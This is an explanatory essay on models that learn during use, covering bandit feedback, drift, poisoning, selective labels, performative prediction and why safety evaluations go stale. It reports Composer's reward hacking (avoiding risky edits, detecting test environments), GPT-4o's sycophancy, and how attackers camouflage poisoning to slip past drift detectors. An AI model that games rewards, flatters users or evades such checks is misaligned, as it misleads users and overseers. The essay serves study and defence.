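# Poisoning and drift in models that learn while in use

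## How a model learns while it is in use

In online learning, a model keeps training on the data it receives in use. In each round, the model acts, receives feedback, and updates before the next round begins. In batch learning, the more familiar method, developers collect a dataset, train a model on it, test it and deploy it. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then stay fixed until someone trains a replacement. Online learning suits problems that change faster than developers can retrain and replace a model, such as news, advertising, spam and fraud. It also gives anyone who can send the model an input, or react to its output, a small influence on what it learns.

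Yahoo's front page provides a well-documented case. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built an algorithm that picks a news article for each visitor. A round of their scheme goes like this:

1. Input: a visitor arrives, and the algorithm receives features that describe the visitor and each available article.
2. Action: the algorithm picks one article, relying on the clicks it has recorded so far.
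3. Feedback: the visitor clicks or doesn't, which the algorithm records as a 1 or a 0.
4. Update: the algorithm adds this observation to its estimates, so the next visitor meets a slightly different algorithm.

On a Yahoo dataset of more than 33 million events, a method that considered who the visitor was earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that did not.

A smaller version of the same problem will serve as the running example. A recommender has two headlines, A and B, and shows one of them to each reader. It knows nothing about the readers. A's true click rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, but the recommender has to find that out from clicks. (Real click rates run far lower; these make the arithmetic easy.)

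### How often real systems update

Deployed systems differ mainly in how long one trip round this loop takes. A model that its owner retrains once a year is at the slow end, and most large language models are near it. The Transformer news article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a frontier model's weights stay frozen after deployment, and that a chatbot's apparent memory of a user is a separate database of notes which the model can look up. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months.

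Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and learns from which suggestions people accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor report shipping an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking each candidate against a set of tests.

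Recommenders update even more often. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a production system at ByteDance that trains online. They built it because general-purpose frameworks completely separate training from serving, which prevents a model from responding to customer feedback in real time. They accepted some loss of reliability to get that speed. The Yahoo algorithm updates most often, after every observation.

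Even a system retrained only once a year learns from its users if each new training set includes the past year's logs. The users' influence just takes longer to appear.

### What the learner sees, and how to score it

If the recommender shows a reader B, it learns whether they clicked on B but not whether they would have clicked on A. This is called bandit feedback, meaning that the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. With full-information feedback, it would also see how every other possible action would have done. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives an everyday example of each. An investor who buys one stock can still look up how all the others did that day, which is full information, while a news site learns only about the headline it displayed. Some problems fall in between. For example, a shop that makes a sale at one price knows that the customer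 would also have bought at any lower price.

The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with different payoffs. Each of the $K$ actions open to the learner is therefore called an "arm".

A learner with bandit feedback has to experiment. Suppose readers click on headline A with probability 0.6 and headline B with probability 0.4, and a recommender tries each once, then always shows the one with the higher average click rate. With probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, the first reader ignores A and the second clicks on B, which leaves A's average at 0 and B's at 1. B's average will fall towards 0.4 as more readers arrive, but it can never reach 0, so the recommender never shows A again. After two rounds, about one run in six is stuck on the worse headline, even without an attacker.

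The simplest remedy, $\epsilon$-greedy, shows the headline with the best average with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a randomly chosen headline with probability $\epsilon$. Every headline keeps getting trials, so the effect of a bad start fades. To correct for rarely taken actions, many bandit algorithms also use importance weighting, which divides an observed outcome by the probability of the action that produced it.

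Regret is the standard score for such a learner: its total shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. Write $r_{t,a}$ for the reward that action $a$ would bring in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the action the learner actually took. Over $T$ rounds the regret is

$$R_T = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}.$$

The first sum is what the single best action would have earned if the learner had used it every round, and the second is what the learner earned. The formula applies even if no true click rates exist; *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) uses the same definition for an adversary who picks new losses every round. Computing regret requires the rewards of actions the learner didn't take, so a learner under bandit feedback cannot compute its own. Theorists prove bounds on regret, and experimenters measure it in simulations where all the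 rewards are known.

When the rates are fixed, as with the two headlines, averages are easier to work with. Always showing A for 10,000 rounds gets $0.6 \times 10{,}000 = 6{,}000$ clicks on average, and always showing B gets 4,000, so the regret of always showing B is 2,000 clicks. In any particular run, chance would typically change this figure by about 70.

For comparison, an $\epsilon$-greedy recommender with $\epsilon = 0.1$ that has correctly settled on A still shows B in about 5% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it shows B about 500 times and loses 0.2 clicks each time, or about 100 clicks in total. A recommender that always shows B loses 0.2 clicks in every round. Shrinking $\epsilon$ over time at a suitable rate makes the average loss per round fall towards zero, which is what people usually mean when they say that a bandit algorithm "learns".

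Regret compares a learner with the best fixed action because no learner could match the best choice in every round. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* points out that minimising regret is hopeless unless one restricts which sequences of decisions count as competitors. But this restriction can hide losses when the world changes. Suppose the two click rates swap after 5,000 rounds. Showing either headline throughout earns 5,000 clicks, while switching at the right moment earns 6,000. A learner with 5,000 clicks therefore has zero regret, even though it missed 1,000 clicks. Li and colleagues use a more demanding comparison, against the article with the highest expected payoff for each visitor.

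### Drift, and why it forces updating

Concept drift is a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The two forms require different fixes, and both can occur with the headlines.

Drift can come from a change in the inputs, such as the mix of readers. Suppose A's rate of 0.6 is an average over two equally large groups, commuters who click on it 80% of the time and students who click on it 40% of the time. Commuters click on B 20% of the time and students 60%. When term begins, students become 90% of the readership, so A's average falls to 0.44 and B's rises to 0.56. B is now the better headline, although no reader's preferences have changed. A recommender that could tell students from commuters, and had good estimates for each, would have needed no new training.

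In the second form, the same readers start to respond differently. Everyone has heard the news by noon, so people who would have clicked on A at breakfast now skip it. Knowing more about the reader doesn't help, because the old estimates are wrong for every group. The same problem arises in spam filtering when fraudsters stop writing "lottery" and start writing polished prose. Their messages are still spam, but the words that used to identify them no longer do.

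A frozen model can only get worse under drift of the second kind, and collecting more of the old data won't prevent this. Malware detectors trained on files from one period do well on files from around that time but deteriorate quickly on files from months or years later, even when the training set was large. Language models have a similar problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that has no information about libraries released in March and repeats a mistake however often its users correct it.

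Some developers watch a model's error rate and retrain when it jumps, which means accepting bad predictions until then. Others update the model continuously and give old data less weight. This lets the model adapt faster, but it also gives every user more influence, including users who mean harm. For example, one reader's click moves a news recommender's estimate by at most a millionth if it averages over the last million showings of a headline, but by up to a thousandth if it averages over only the last thousand so that it can notice a fading story.

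### Poisoning, evasion and noise

Poisoning means changing what a model learns by supplying or altering data or feedback it trains on. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer evades a filter by misspelling a word to get one message through, but poisons it by sending a flood of messages so that it learns to accept his later ones.

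*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the deployment stage. This division works well for a model that trains once. An online system trains while it is deployed, so a single email can both evade a spam filter and poison it. If the email gets past the filter and the recipient doesn't report it, the filter may later learn from it as an example of legitimate mail.

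The same authors consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. But most of the documented cases they list involve systems that kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them, which largely removed that difficulty. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, updated on its conversations with users, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family and caused the service to misclassify it. All three attacks began after the system's release and relied on later updates to take effect.

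Drift creates some of these openings. Industrial plants often retrain their cyberattack detectors because the machinery's normal readings shift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later treats the real attack as normal.

Random noise also corrupts training data, but learners cope with it far better than with deliberate errors. If the recommender's logging software flips one record in ten at random, turning clicks into non-clicks and the reverse, A's recorded rate becomes $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and B's becomes 0.42. A is still ahead, and random flipping would have to hit half of all records to erase its lead. But if an attacker chooses which tenth of each headline's records to flip, he can turn clicks on A into non-clicks and non-clicks on B into clicks. Both recorded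 rates are then 0.5, and any more flips put B ahead. More data doesn't help the recommender either, as long as the attacker keeps up his share, because his errors all favor B.

Errors can consistently push training in one direction even without an attacker. Cursor's engineers at first discarded any training example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model was therefore never penalized for a broken command on a hard task, and training reinforced broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The company's own reward rules caused the problem by accident, so it isn't poisoning, but a poisoner relies on the same mechanism.

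What an attacker can do depends on what he controls:

- The inputs. On a malware-sharing service anyone can submit a file, but antivirus software assigns the label. Security researchers call an attack under this limit "clean-label".
- The labels. Someone with many email accounts can mark spam as legitimate.
- The rewards. An attacker who sits between the readers and the recommender, or who has access to its logs, can delete clicks on A or invent clicks on B.
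- Only a user's ordinary actions. He visits the site like everyone else, clicks on B when he sees it and ignores A.

The last of these looks like the weakest position, but it is also the hardest to take away because honest users need the same access. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues give for Cursor Tab, an accepted suggestion counts 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. Anyone with an account produces these rewards by pressing a key or not pressing it. Such feedback can be camouflaged, meaning it passes every check the learner applies to ordinary data. Timing also matters, because a weak adversary must fix the corruption of each action before the learner draws one, while a strong adversary chooses after seeing the draw.

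In the running example, the attacker wants the site to show B, perhaps because he wrote it or because it links to something he sells. He can only affect which clicks the recommender records; he can't edit its code or its estimates. Without his interference, the $\epsilon$-greedy recommender above would show B about 500 times in 10,000 rounds once it had settled on A. If he gets it to show B in all 10,000, the site loses 2,000 clicks.

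## Why a held-out test stops describing the model

Developers usually judge a model by a held-out test. They set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count its mistakes on the part they set aside. The model can't have memorized the answers to those examples, so its error rate on them is an estimate of its error rate on new examples of the same kind.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the precision of this estimate. Write $q$ for the model's true error rate and $\hat q$ for its error rate on $n$ independently drawn test examples. For any margin $m$,

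$$P\big(|\hat q - q| > m\big) \le 2\exp(-2nm^2).$$

With 10,000 examples, the estimate falls within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time, however large or complicated the model is.

The inequality covers one fixed model and one fixed source of examples. To conclude from it that a model will do well in use, a developer needs four premises:

1. The tested model is the deployed model.
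2. The test data resemble the data that the model will meet in use.
3. The model does not influence those data.
4. The developer knows the outcome for every test input.

A model that reads handwritten postcodes comes close to meeting all the assumptions behind a held-out test. Its weights stay fixed, handwriting changes slowly, people don't change how they write because of the sorting machine, and a clerk can label every test image. Online learning makes weaker assumptions. According to Mohri's lecture slides, *Online Learning Basics*, batch learning assumes one fixed distribution for training and testing, while online learning assumes nothing about the distribution and mixes training with testing.

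A model that keeps updating after a test is no longer the model that was tested. For example, a recommender might estimate each headline's click rate from the headline's last thousand showings. After a thousand more showings, the estimate uses none of the clicks it was based on during the test.

Drift can make a test result wrong even if the model stays frozen. Suppose the news site tests the fixed rule "always show A" on 10,000 visits from the summer and measures a click rate close to 0.6. Then term begins, students become 90% of the readers, and the rate falls to 0.44. The measured rate, which was accurate to within a point or so in the summer, is now about 16 points too high. Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the error of the measurement, but only as an estimate of the click rate among summer readers.

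### Outcomes that never enter the record

Bandit feedback undermines the other two premises, because the model's choices determine which outcomes anyone sees. A lender, for example, finds out whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call these outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail decisions have the same structure, because if a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

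D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its human loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to tell who was right, but it had no such record for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved.

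In an invented example, the officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. The model would approve 700, including 550 the officers approved and 150 they refused. Of the 550, 45 defaulted. The model's default rate could therefore be anything from 6.4% (45/700), if the other 150 would all have repaid, to 27.9% (195/700), if they would all have defaulted. The range would be just as wide with a million applicants in the same proportions.

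D'Amour's article comments on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who proved how far such a comparison can go without further assumptions. The width of the range is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refuse and the model would approve. A randomized trial of two lending policies narrows the range but doesn't eliminate it. The range narrows because outcomes that would go unobserved under one policy can be observed under the other. Comparing the two live policies with each other is easier, and the trial data do determine the difference in how well they classify applicants.

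A lender that retrains its model on its own records can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which every applicant would repay. A feature $x$ equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model gives each applicant the score $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is adjustable between 0 and some maximum, and approves scores of zero or more. If $\theta$ starts above zero, the lender approves only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes $\theta$ to its maximum, and the model then rates the other 90% as bad risks with the lowest score it can give. If the lender had records of everyone's outcomes, retraining would have set $\theta$ to zero and the model would have approved everyone.

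This model would be right every time in a test on approved applicants, but it is right for only 10% of all applicants. The example is contrived, since a single number ties the two groups' scores together. A model with a separate estimate for each group wouldn't be pushed in the wrong direction, but it would still learn nothing about the other 90% of applicants. The problem extends beyond contrived examples. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, researchers have found that tests of credit models on approved applicants systematically misstate accuracy and fairness for the full population.

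Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender choose a plausible range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and train the model against the worst case within that range. In their lending simulations, the results came close to those of retraining with every outcome on record. But the lender needs a believable range for people it has never lent to, and a range as wide as 0 to 1, though always correct, doesn't help much.

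### Testing on each example before training on it

When data arrive in a stream, researchers often replace the held-out test with prequential evaluation, or "test-then-train". They use each new example first to test the current model and then to train it. Every version is therefore tested on the most recent data available, which it hasn't trained on. This corrects much of the inaccuracy that updating and drift cause in a held-out test.

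The resulting score, the prequential error rate, averages over many versions of the model, most of which no longer exist. Suppose a spam filter gets half of its first 1,000 emails wrong and then 10% of the next 9,000. Its prequential error rate is 14%, but the current version's error rate is 10%. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes this overestimate and describes two remedies: a sliding window that counts only recent examples, and a fading factor that shrinks the weight of older ones. Both make the score noisier. Over the last 1,000 emails, chance typically moves a 10% error rate by about one point, and over the last 100 by about three.

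A more serious weakness is that an attacker's data enter the test as well as the training. Suppose genuine readers of the news site click on A at a rate of 0.6 and on B at a rate of 0.4, while an attacker generates a fifth of the traffic, always clicks on B and never clicks on A. While the site shows A, it records a click rate of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. When it switches to B, the recorded rate rises to $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52$. The site measures an improvement of four percentage points, although the click rate among genuine readers has fallen by twenty.

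Prequential scores can also support a guarantee about a model that the developer means to freeze, through a technique called online-to-batch conversion. Let $h_t$ be the version that meets example $t$, let $\ell_t(h_t)$ be its loss on that example (between 0 and 1), and let $L(h_t)$ be its expected loss on a new one. If the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, each prequential score is a fair one-example test of the version that earned it. The errors of these small tests largely cancel, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

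$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(h_t) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.012. The left-hand side is the expected loss when the developer picks one of the $T$ versions at random and freezes it. For convex losses, such as squared error, averaging the versions' predictions does at least as well. A bound on regret is therefore useful for batch learning too. The learner's average observed loss exceeds the best fixed model's by only $R_T/T$, so if regret grows slowly, the frozen model will be nearly as good as the best one available.

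The guarantee assumes that examples come from a fixed source. *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) relaxes the requirement that examples be independent, letting each depend on earlier ones as long as the dependence fades. But the process must still be stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern doesn't change over time. Drift violates that condition, and so does an attacker who changes what he sends. The guarantee also covers only a frozen past version of the learner, not the versions that later updates produce.

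### Estimates from logged actions

Neither method gives the news site a value for an action it didn't take. Suppose it mostly shows A, shows B at random in 10% of rounds, and wants to know from its logs how well it would do by always showing B. Importance weighting, the correction for rarely taken actions, can answer this. If $p_t$ is the probability with which the site showed B in round $t$, its estimate of B's click rate is

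$$\hat v_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = B\}\; r_{t,B}}{p_t},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a_t = B\}$ equals 1 in rounds where the site showed B and 0 otherwise.

With $p_t = 0.1$, each click on B counts tenfold. In 1,000 rounds, readers see B about 100 times and click on it about 40 times. Those clicks count as 400 over 1,000 rounds, which gives an estimate of 0.4, B's true rate. The estimate is right on average, even though the log has no outcome for B in nine rounds out of ten.

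An attacker who turns one non-click on B into a click adds $10/1{,}000 = 0.01$ to B's estimated click rate. The same change to A, which appears in the other 90% of rounds, adds about 0.001. Weights that correct for rare actions therefore also amplify any corruption in the data on those actions. A shift of 0.01 is hard to spot because chance alone typically moves B's estimate by about 0.06 over 1,000 rounds.

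Importance weighting also requires that every action of interest had some chance of happening. A lender with a strict cutoff never approves applicants below it, so it has no outcomes for them to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition, known as positivity, rarely holds under selective labels, because the people whom human decision-makers find easiest to refuse never appear in the labeled data. The lender could restore positivity by approving, say, 2% of applicants below its cutoff at random, but it would expect to lose money on those loans, and each of their outcomes would get a weight of 50.

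When the probabilities depend on human judgment, someone also has to estimate them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, treats such weighting as a principled correction when its assumptions hold. But if nobody could observe whether a patient would have recovered, weighting does not provide a true outcome to check the prediction against.

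### Predictions that change the outcome

So far the lender's model has affected only which outcomes go on record. It can also change the outcomes themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. In place of a single data distribution, they write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and they judge the model by its performative risk,

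$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

which is its expected loss on the data it brings about. A held-out test measures loss on data from before the model's release, or from the time of an earlier model.

*Performative Prediction* gives the example of a coin flip whose outcome depends partly on the model's prediction. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The actual probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + s\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the pattern already in the world and $s$ is how strongly a prediction pulls the outcome towards itself. If both are 0.2, coins with $X=1$ land heads 70% of the time before any model is in use. A model trained on those data predicts 70% and looks perfectly calibrated in a held-out test. Once the model is released, its prediction raises the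 actual frequency to 74%. The developer retrains, the model predicts 74%, and the frequency rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, prediction and frequency converge at 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss meets certain smoothness and convexity conditions and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

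A stable model need not be the best one. In the coin example, the model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83% when the actual frequency is 77%. It is badly calibrated, but its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 at the stable point to 0.183. The gap can be far larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

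*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an online algorithm converges to performative stability if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But a learner with low regret can still settle on a poor model, because the model's predictions influence the data that seem to confirm it.

The framework doesn't obviously cover attackers, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at different times produces the same distribution. An attacker who watches the model and changes his behavior from week to week breaks that assumption, as does ordinary drift.

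### Two companies that train on users' reactions

A/B tests avoid several of these difficulties. The company gives a random share of its users the new version and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. Both versions are live, so the comparison includes at least their immediate effects on users and doesn't require outcomes for actions that nobody took. But the company still has to choose which reactions count as good.

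OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely, and it combines several reward signals to produce the ratings. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

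The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

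OpenAI's account mentions no attacker, and continual updating wasn't the cause either, since OpenAI tested a finished version and then released it. The offline evaluations didn't cover the behavior that mattered. The A/B tests involved real users, but they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. A model trained this way will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. Someone trying to steer the model on purpose could have used the same feedback buttons.

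OpenAI's remedies mostly add other kinds of evidence. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to its experts' hands-on impressions, and block a launch over the model's behavior even if the A/B results looked good.

Cursor routinely trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. (SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026 and has since renamed its editor Grok Build, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports.) Jackson and colleagues described the system, which they call real-time reinforcement learning, in March 2026. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version, or checkpoint, through evaluations that include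 its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The company keeps the cycle to about five hours, partly so that the training data come entirely or almost entirely from the version being trained.

The company's A/B tests on Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. A thumbs-up may only reflect flattery, so it is weaker evidence of quality than an edit that stays in a working codebase, where bad code tends to cause problems.

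The same system also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which training rewards a behavior that scores well without doing what the developers wanted. One was the broken commands already described. In the other, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary ones. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Jackson and colleagues hadn't caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

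A model can improve one of the A/B measures by avoiding risky edits. Suppose 95% of an agent's edits survive on 80 easy tasks and 50% survive on 20 hard ones. If the agent attempts every task, 86% of its edits survive. If it asks questions on the hard tasks instead of editing, the figure rises to 95%, but 20 users don't have their code yet. To catch this, a developer has to track how often the agent makes an edit as well as how often the edit survives.

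Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use increases the risk of reward hacking, but they argue that it also makes hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The argument therefore depends on how well the reward captures what users want. In coding, users often have an independent check because they can see whether the program runs. The people whom GPT-4o flattered had no comparable check, and many of them liked the result.

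### Whether evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that evaluations expire once a model learns during deployment. A government institute might test and report on a model $M$, while users go on to use its updated versions $M'$, $M''$ and so on. The Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals. Many of them are telling the truth, and they are happier when the assistant complies. If it trains on their satisfaction, it will refuse less and less, even if nobody attacks it. The model may also learn from the evaluation itself, and get better at passing tests without getting any safer.

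The claim that evaluations expire is right about a recommender that updates after every click, but too broad for a model that, like Cursor's, changes only through gated checkpoints. A checkpoint doesn't change between its release and the next one, so evaluators have a fixed model to retest, if only for a few hours. The Initiative concedes that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next discrete update. A developer who uses gated checkpoints can also run the tests on a copy and keep them out of the training data.

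Repeating the tests before each release helps less with evaluations that take a long time. A release every five hours makes about 1,750 versions a year. An automated benchmark can run on every version, but a team of experts who need several weeks to probe a model for help with biological weapons cannot test each one, so their results still go out of date.

A gate that compares each checkpoint only with the one before can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose it blocks any drop of a full point or more. If each version is a tenth of a point worse than the last, they all pass, and after 100 releases, or about three weeks, the model has lost ten points. Comparing each version with a fixed reference would stop this early. The Initiative suggests a similar check, a limit on how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation if it goes further.

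A model may also behave differently in a test. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes work out whether it is running in a fake environment, and that it then tries tricks to raise its reward. He was talking about training, but a benchmark is also an artificial environment. If the model does the same there, a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves with users, even though the weights are identical.

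Few general-purpose language models learn from live use in this way. The Initiative thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. Transformer considers frozen weights a good thing for now. If a model updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training.

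Cursor remains an exception. In December 2026, when the current version was Composer 2.5, its product page, *Composer*, still featured real-time reinforcement learning among its announcements. Grok 4.20 may be another exception. According to the news site Aigazine, it went through a weekly cycle of collecting user feedback, learning from it and running A/B tests before each release. Otherwise, the clearest cases are still recommenders such as ByteDance's and spam and malware filters.

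A deployed system can also change while its weights stay frozen. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts stored memories and an agent's revisions to its own instructions as forms of continual learning, alongside weight updates. An agent that rewrites its instructions after every job may soon behave in ways its original test never covered. A developer can find and delete a bad memory or instruction, but as the Oxford Initiative points out, nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

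## What makes a poisoned input pass as ordinary data

A developer who can't rely on an old test can still screen the data that the model learns from, but screening catches only data that differ from ordinary data in a way the developer thought to check. A poisoned input is camouflaged if it passes all the checks that a particular learner applies, but another learner's checks may easily catch it.

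Most drift detectors compare two stretches of data, called windows, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. Suppose the news site compares the click rate over the last 1,000 visits with the rate over the 1,000 before that. An attacker's accounts click on every headline for 500 visits, then on none for the next 500, and repeat this. Any 1,000 consecutive visits contain one full cycle, so the two rates differ only by chance and the detector raises no alarm. A detector that compared the last 100 visits with the site's whole history would soon detect the attack.

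Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes such detectors miss. With two adjacent sliding windows and unlimited data, these are the changes that repeat once per window length, as in this example. They then tested the theory on short streams built for the purpose. On a repeating stream, the lowest p-value from the sliding-window detector was between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of 500 runs, which is no sign of drift. A detector that compared the latest data with a growing stretch of history gave p-values of practically zero, a clear sign of drift. On a stream that fluctuated for its first 100 points and then settled, the sliding-window detector found the drift and the other detector missed it. Running both detectors limits an attacker to changes that both miss, but it also raises more false alarms.

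A detector can avoid false alarms by ignoring routine changes in the data. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network using its pressure readings, which follow people's daily and weekly routines. A detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, while one with one-week windows mostly picked out the leak. But a detector that ignores the weekly pattern will also miss an attack that follows the same pattern.

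### Four kinds of camouflage

An attacker can poison a model with inputs that are correctly labeled. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. The altered photographs still showed cats and were still labeled "cat", so a search for wrong labels would find nothing. But a model trained on them tended to answer "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. Security researchers call this a backdoor: the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as the hat, appears. Models trained on the unaltered images already have similar triggers. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture, for example, can be enough to make them answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect planted patterns in general without assuming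 something about the data or the attack.

An attacker can evade a check that examines each change separately by making many small changes. If the news site investigates whenever a headline's click rate moves by more than two percentage points in a day, an attacker can raise B's rate by one point a day, from 0.4 to 0.6 in 20 days, without triggering an investigation.

The attacker can also imitate a change the site's operators expect. At the start of term, for example, he might register accounts and make them click the way students do. The operators want the site to adapt to new students, so they have a reason not to discard these clicks.

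An attacker can also use a site's ordinary feedback buttons in bad faith. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to teach Gmail's filter to let such mail through. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Each report looks like one from an honest user whose mail the filter has misjudged, so checking reports one at a time would not expose the attack, but checking their volume would.

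Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed the filter's behavior. In an earlier experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley used poisoning to make a simpler filter, SpamBayes, useless with access to only 1% of its training messages.

### Honest users who look like attackers

So far, poisoning has meant changing what a model learns by supplying or altering its data. Taken literally, this includes every reader who clicks on a headline. The attacker differs from other readers in that he clicks on B whether or not it interests him, while the site treats his click as a sign of interest.

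Suppose 2% of readers click only on stories about chess. Their clicks are sincere, so they aren't poisoning anything, but their records look stranger than those of an attacker who copies the average reader except on headline B. If the site discards the strangest 2% of readers, it loses the chess fans and keeps the attacker.

Khaddaj and colleagues' own defense could run into this problem. It assumes that the planted trigger is the strongest pattern in the data, roughly the one for which each extra example changes the model most, and it removes the examples that contain this pattern. It worked against a variety of standard attacks. But their example of a strong pattern is a rare breed of dog, since a few more photographs quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. If nobody had attacked the dataset, the defense might well remove the photographs of rare dogs.

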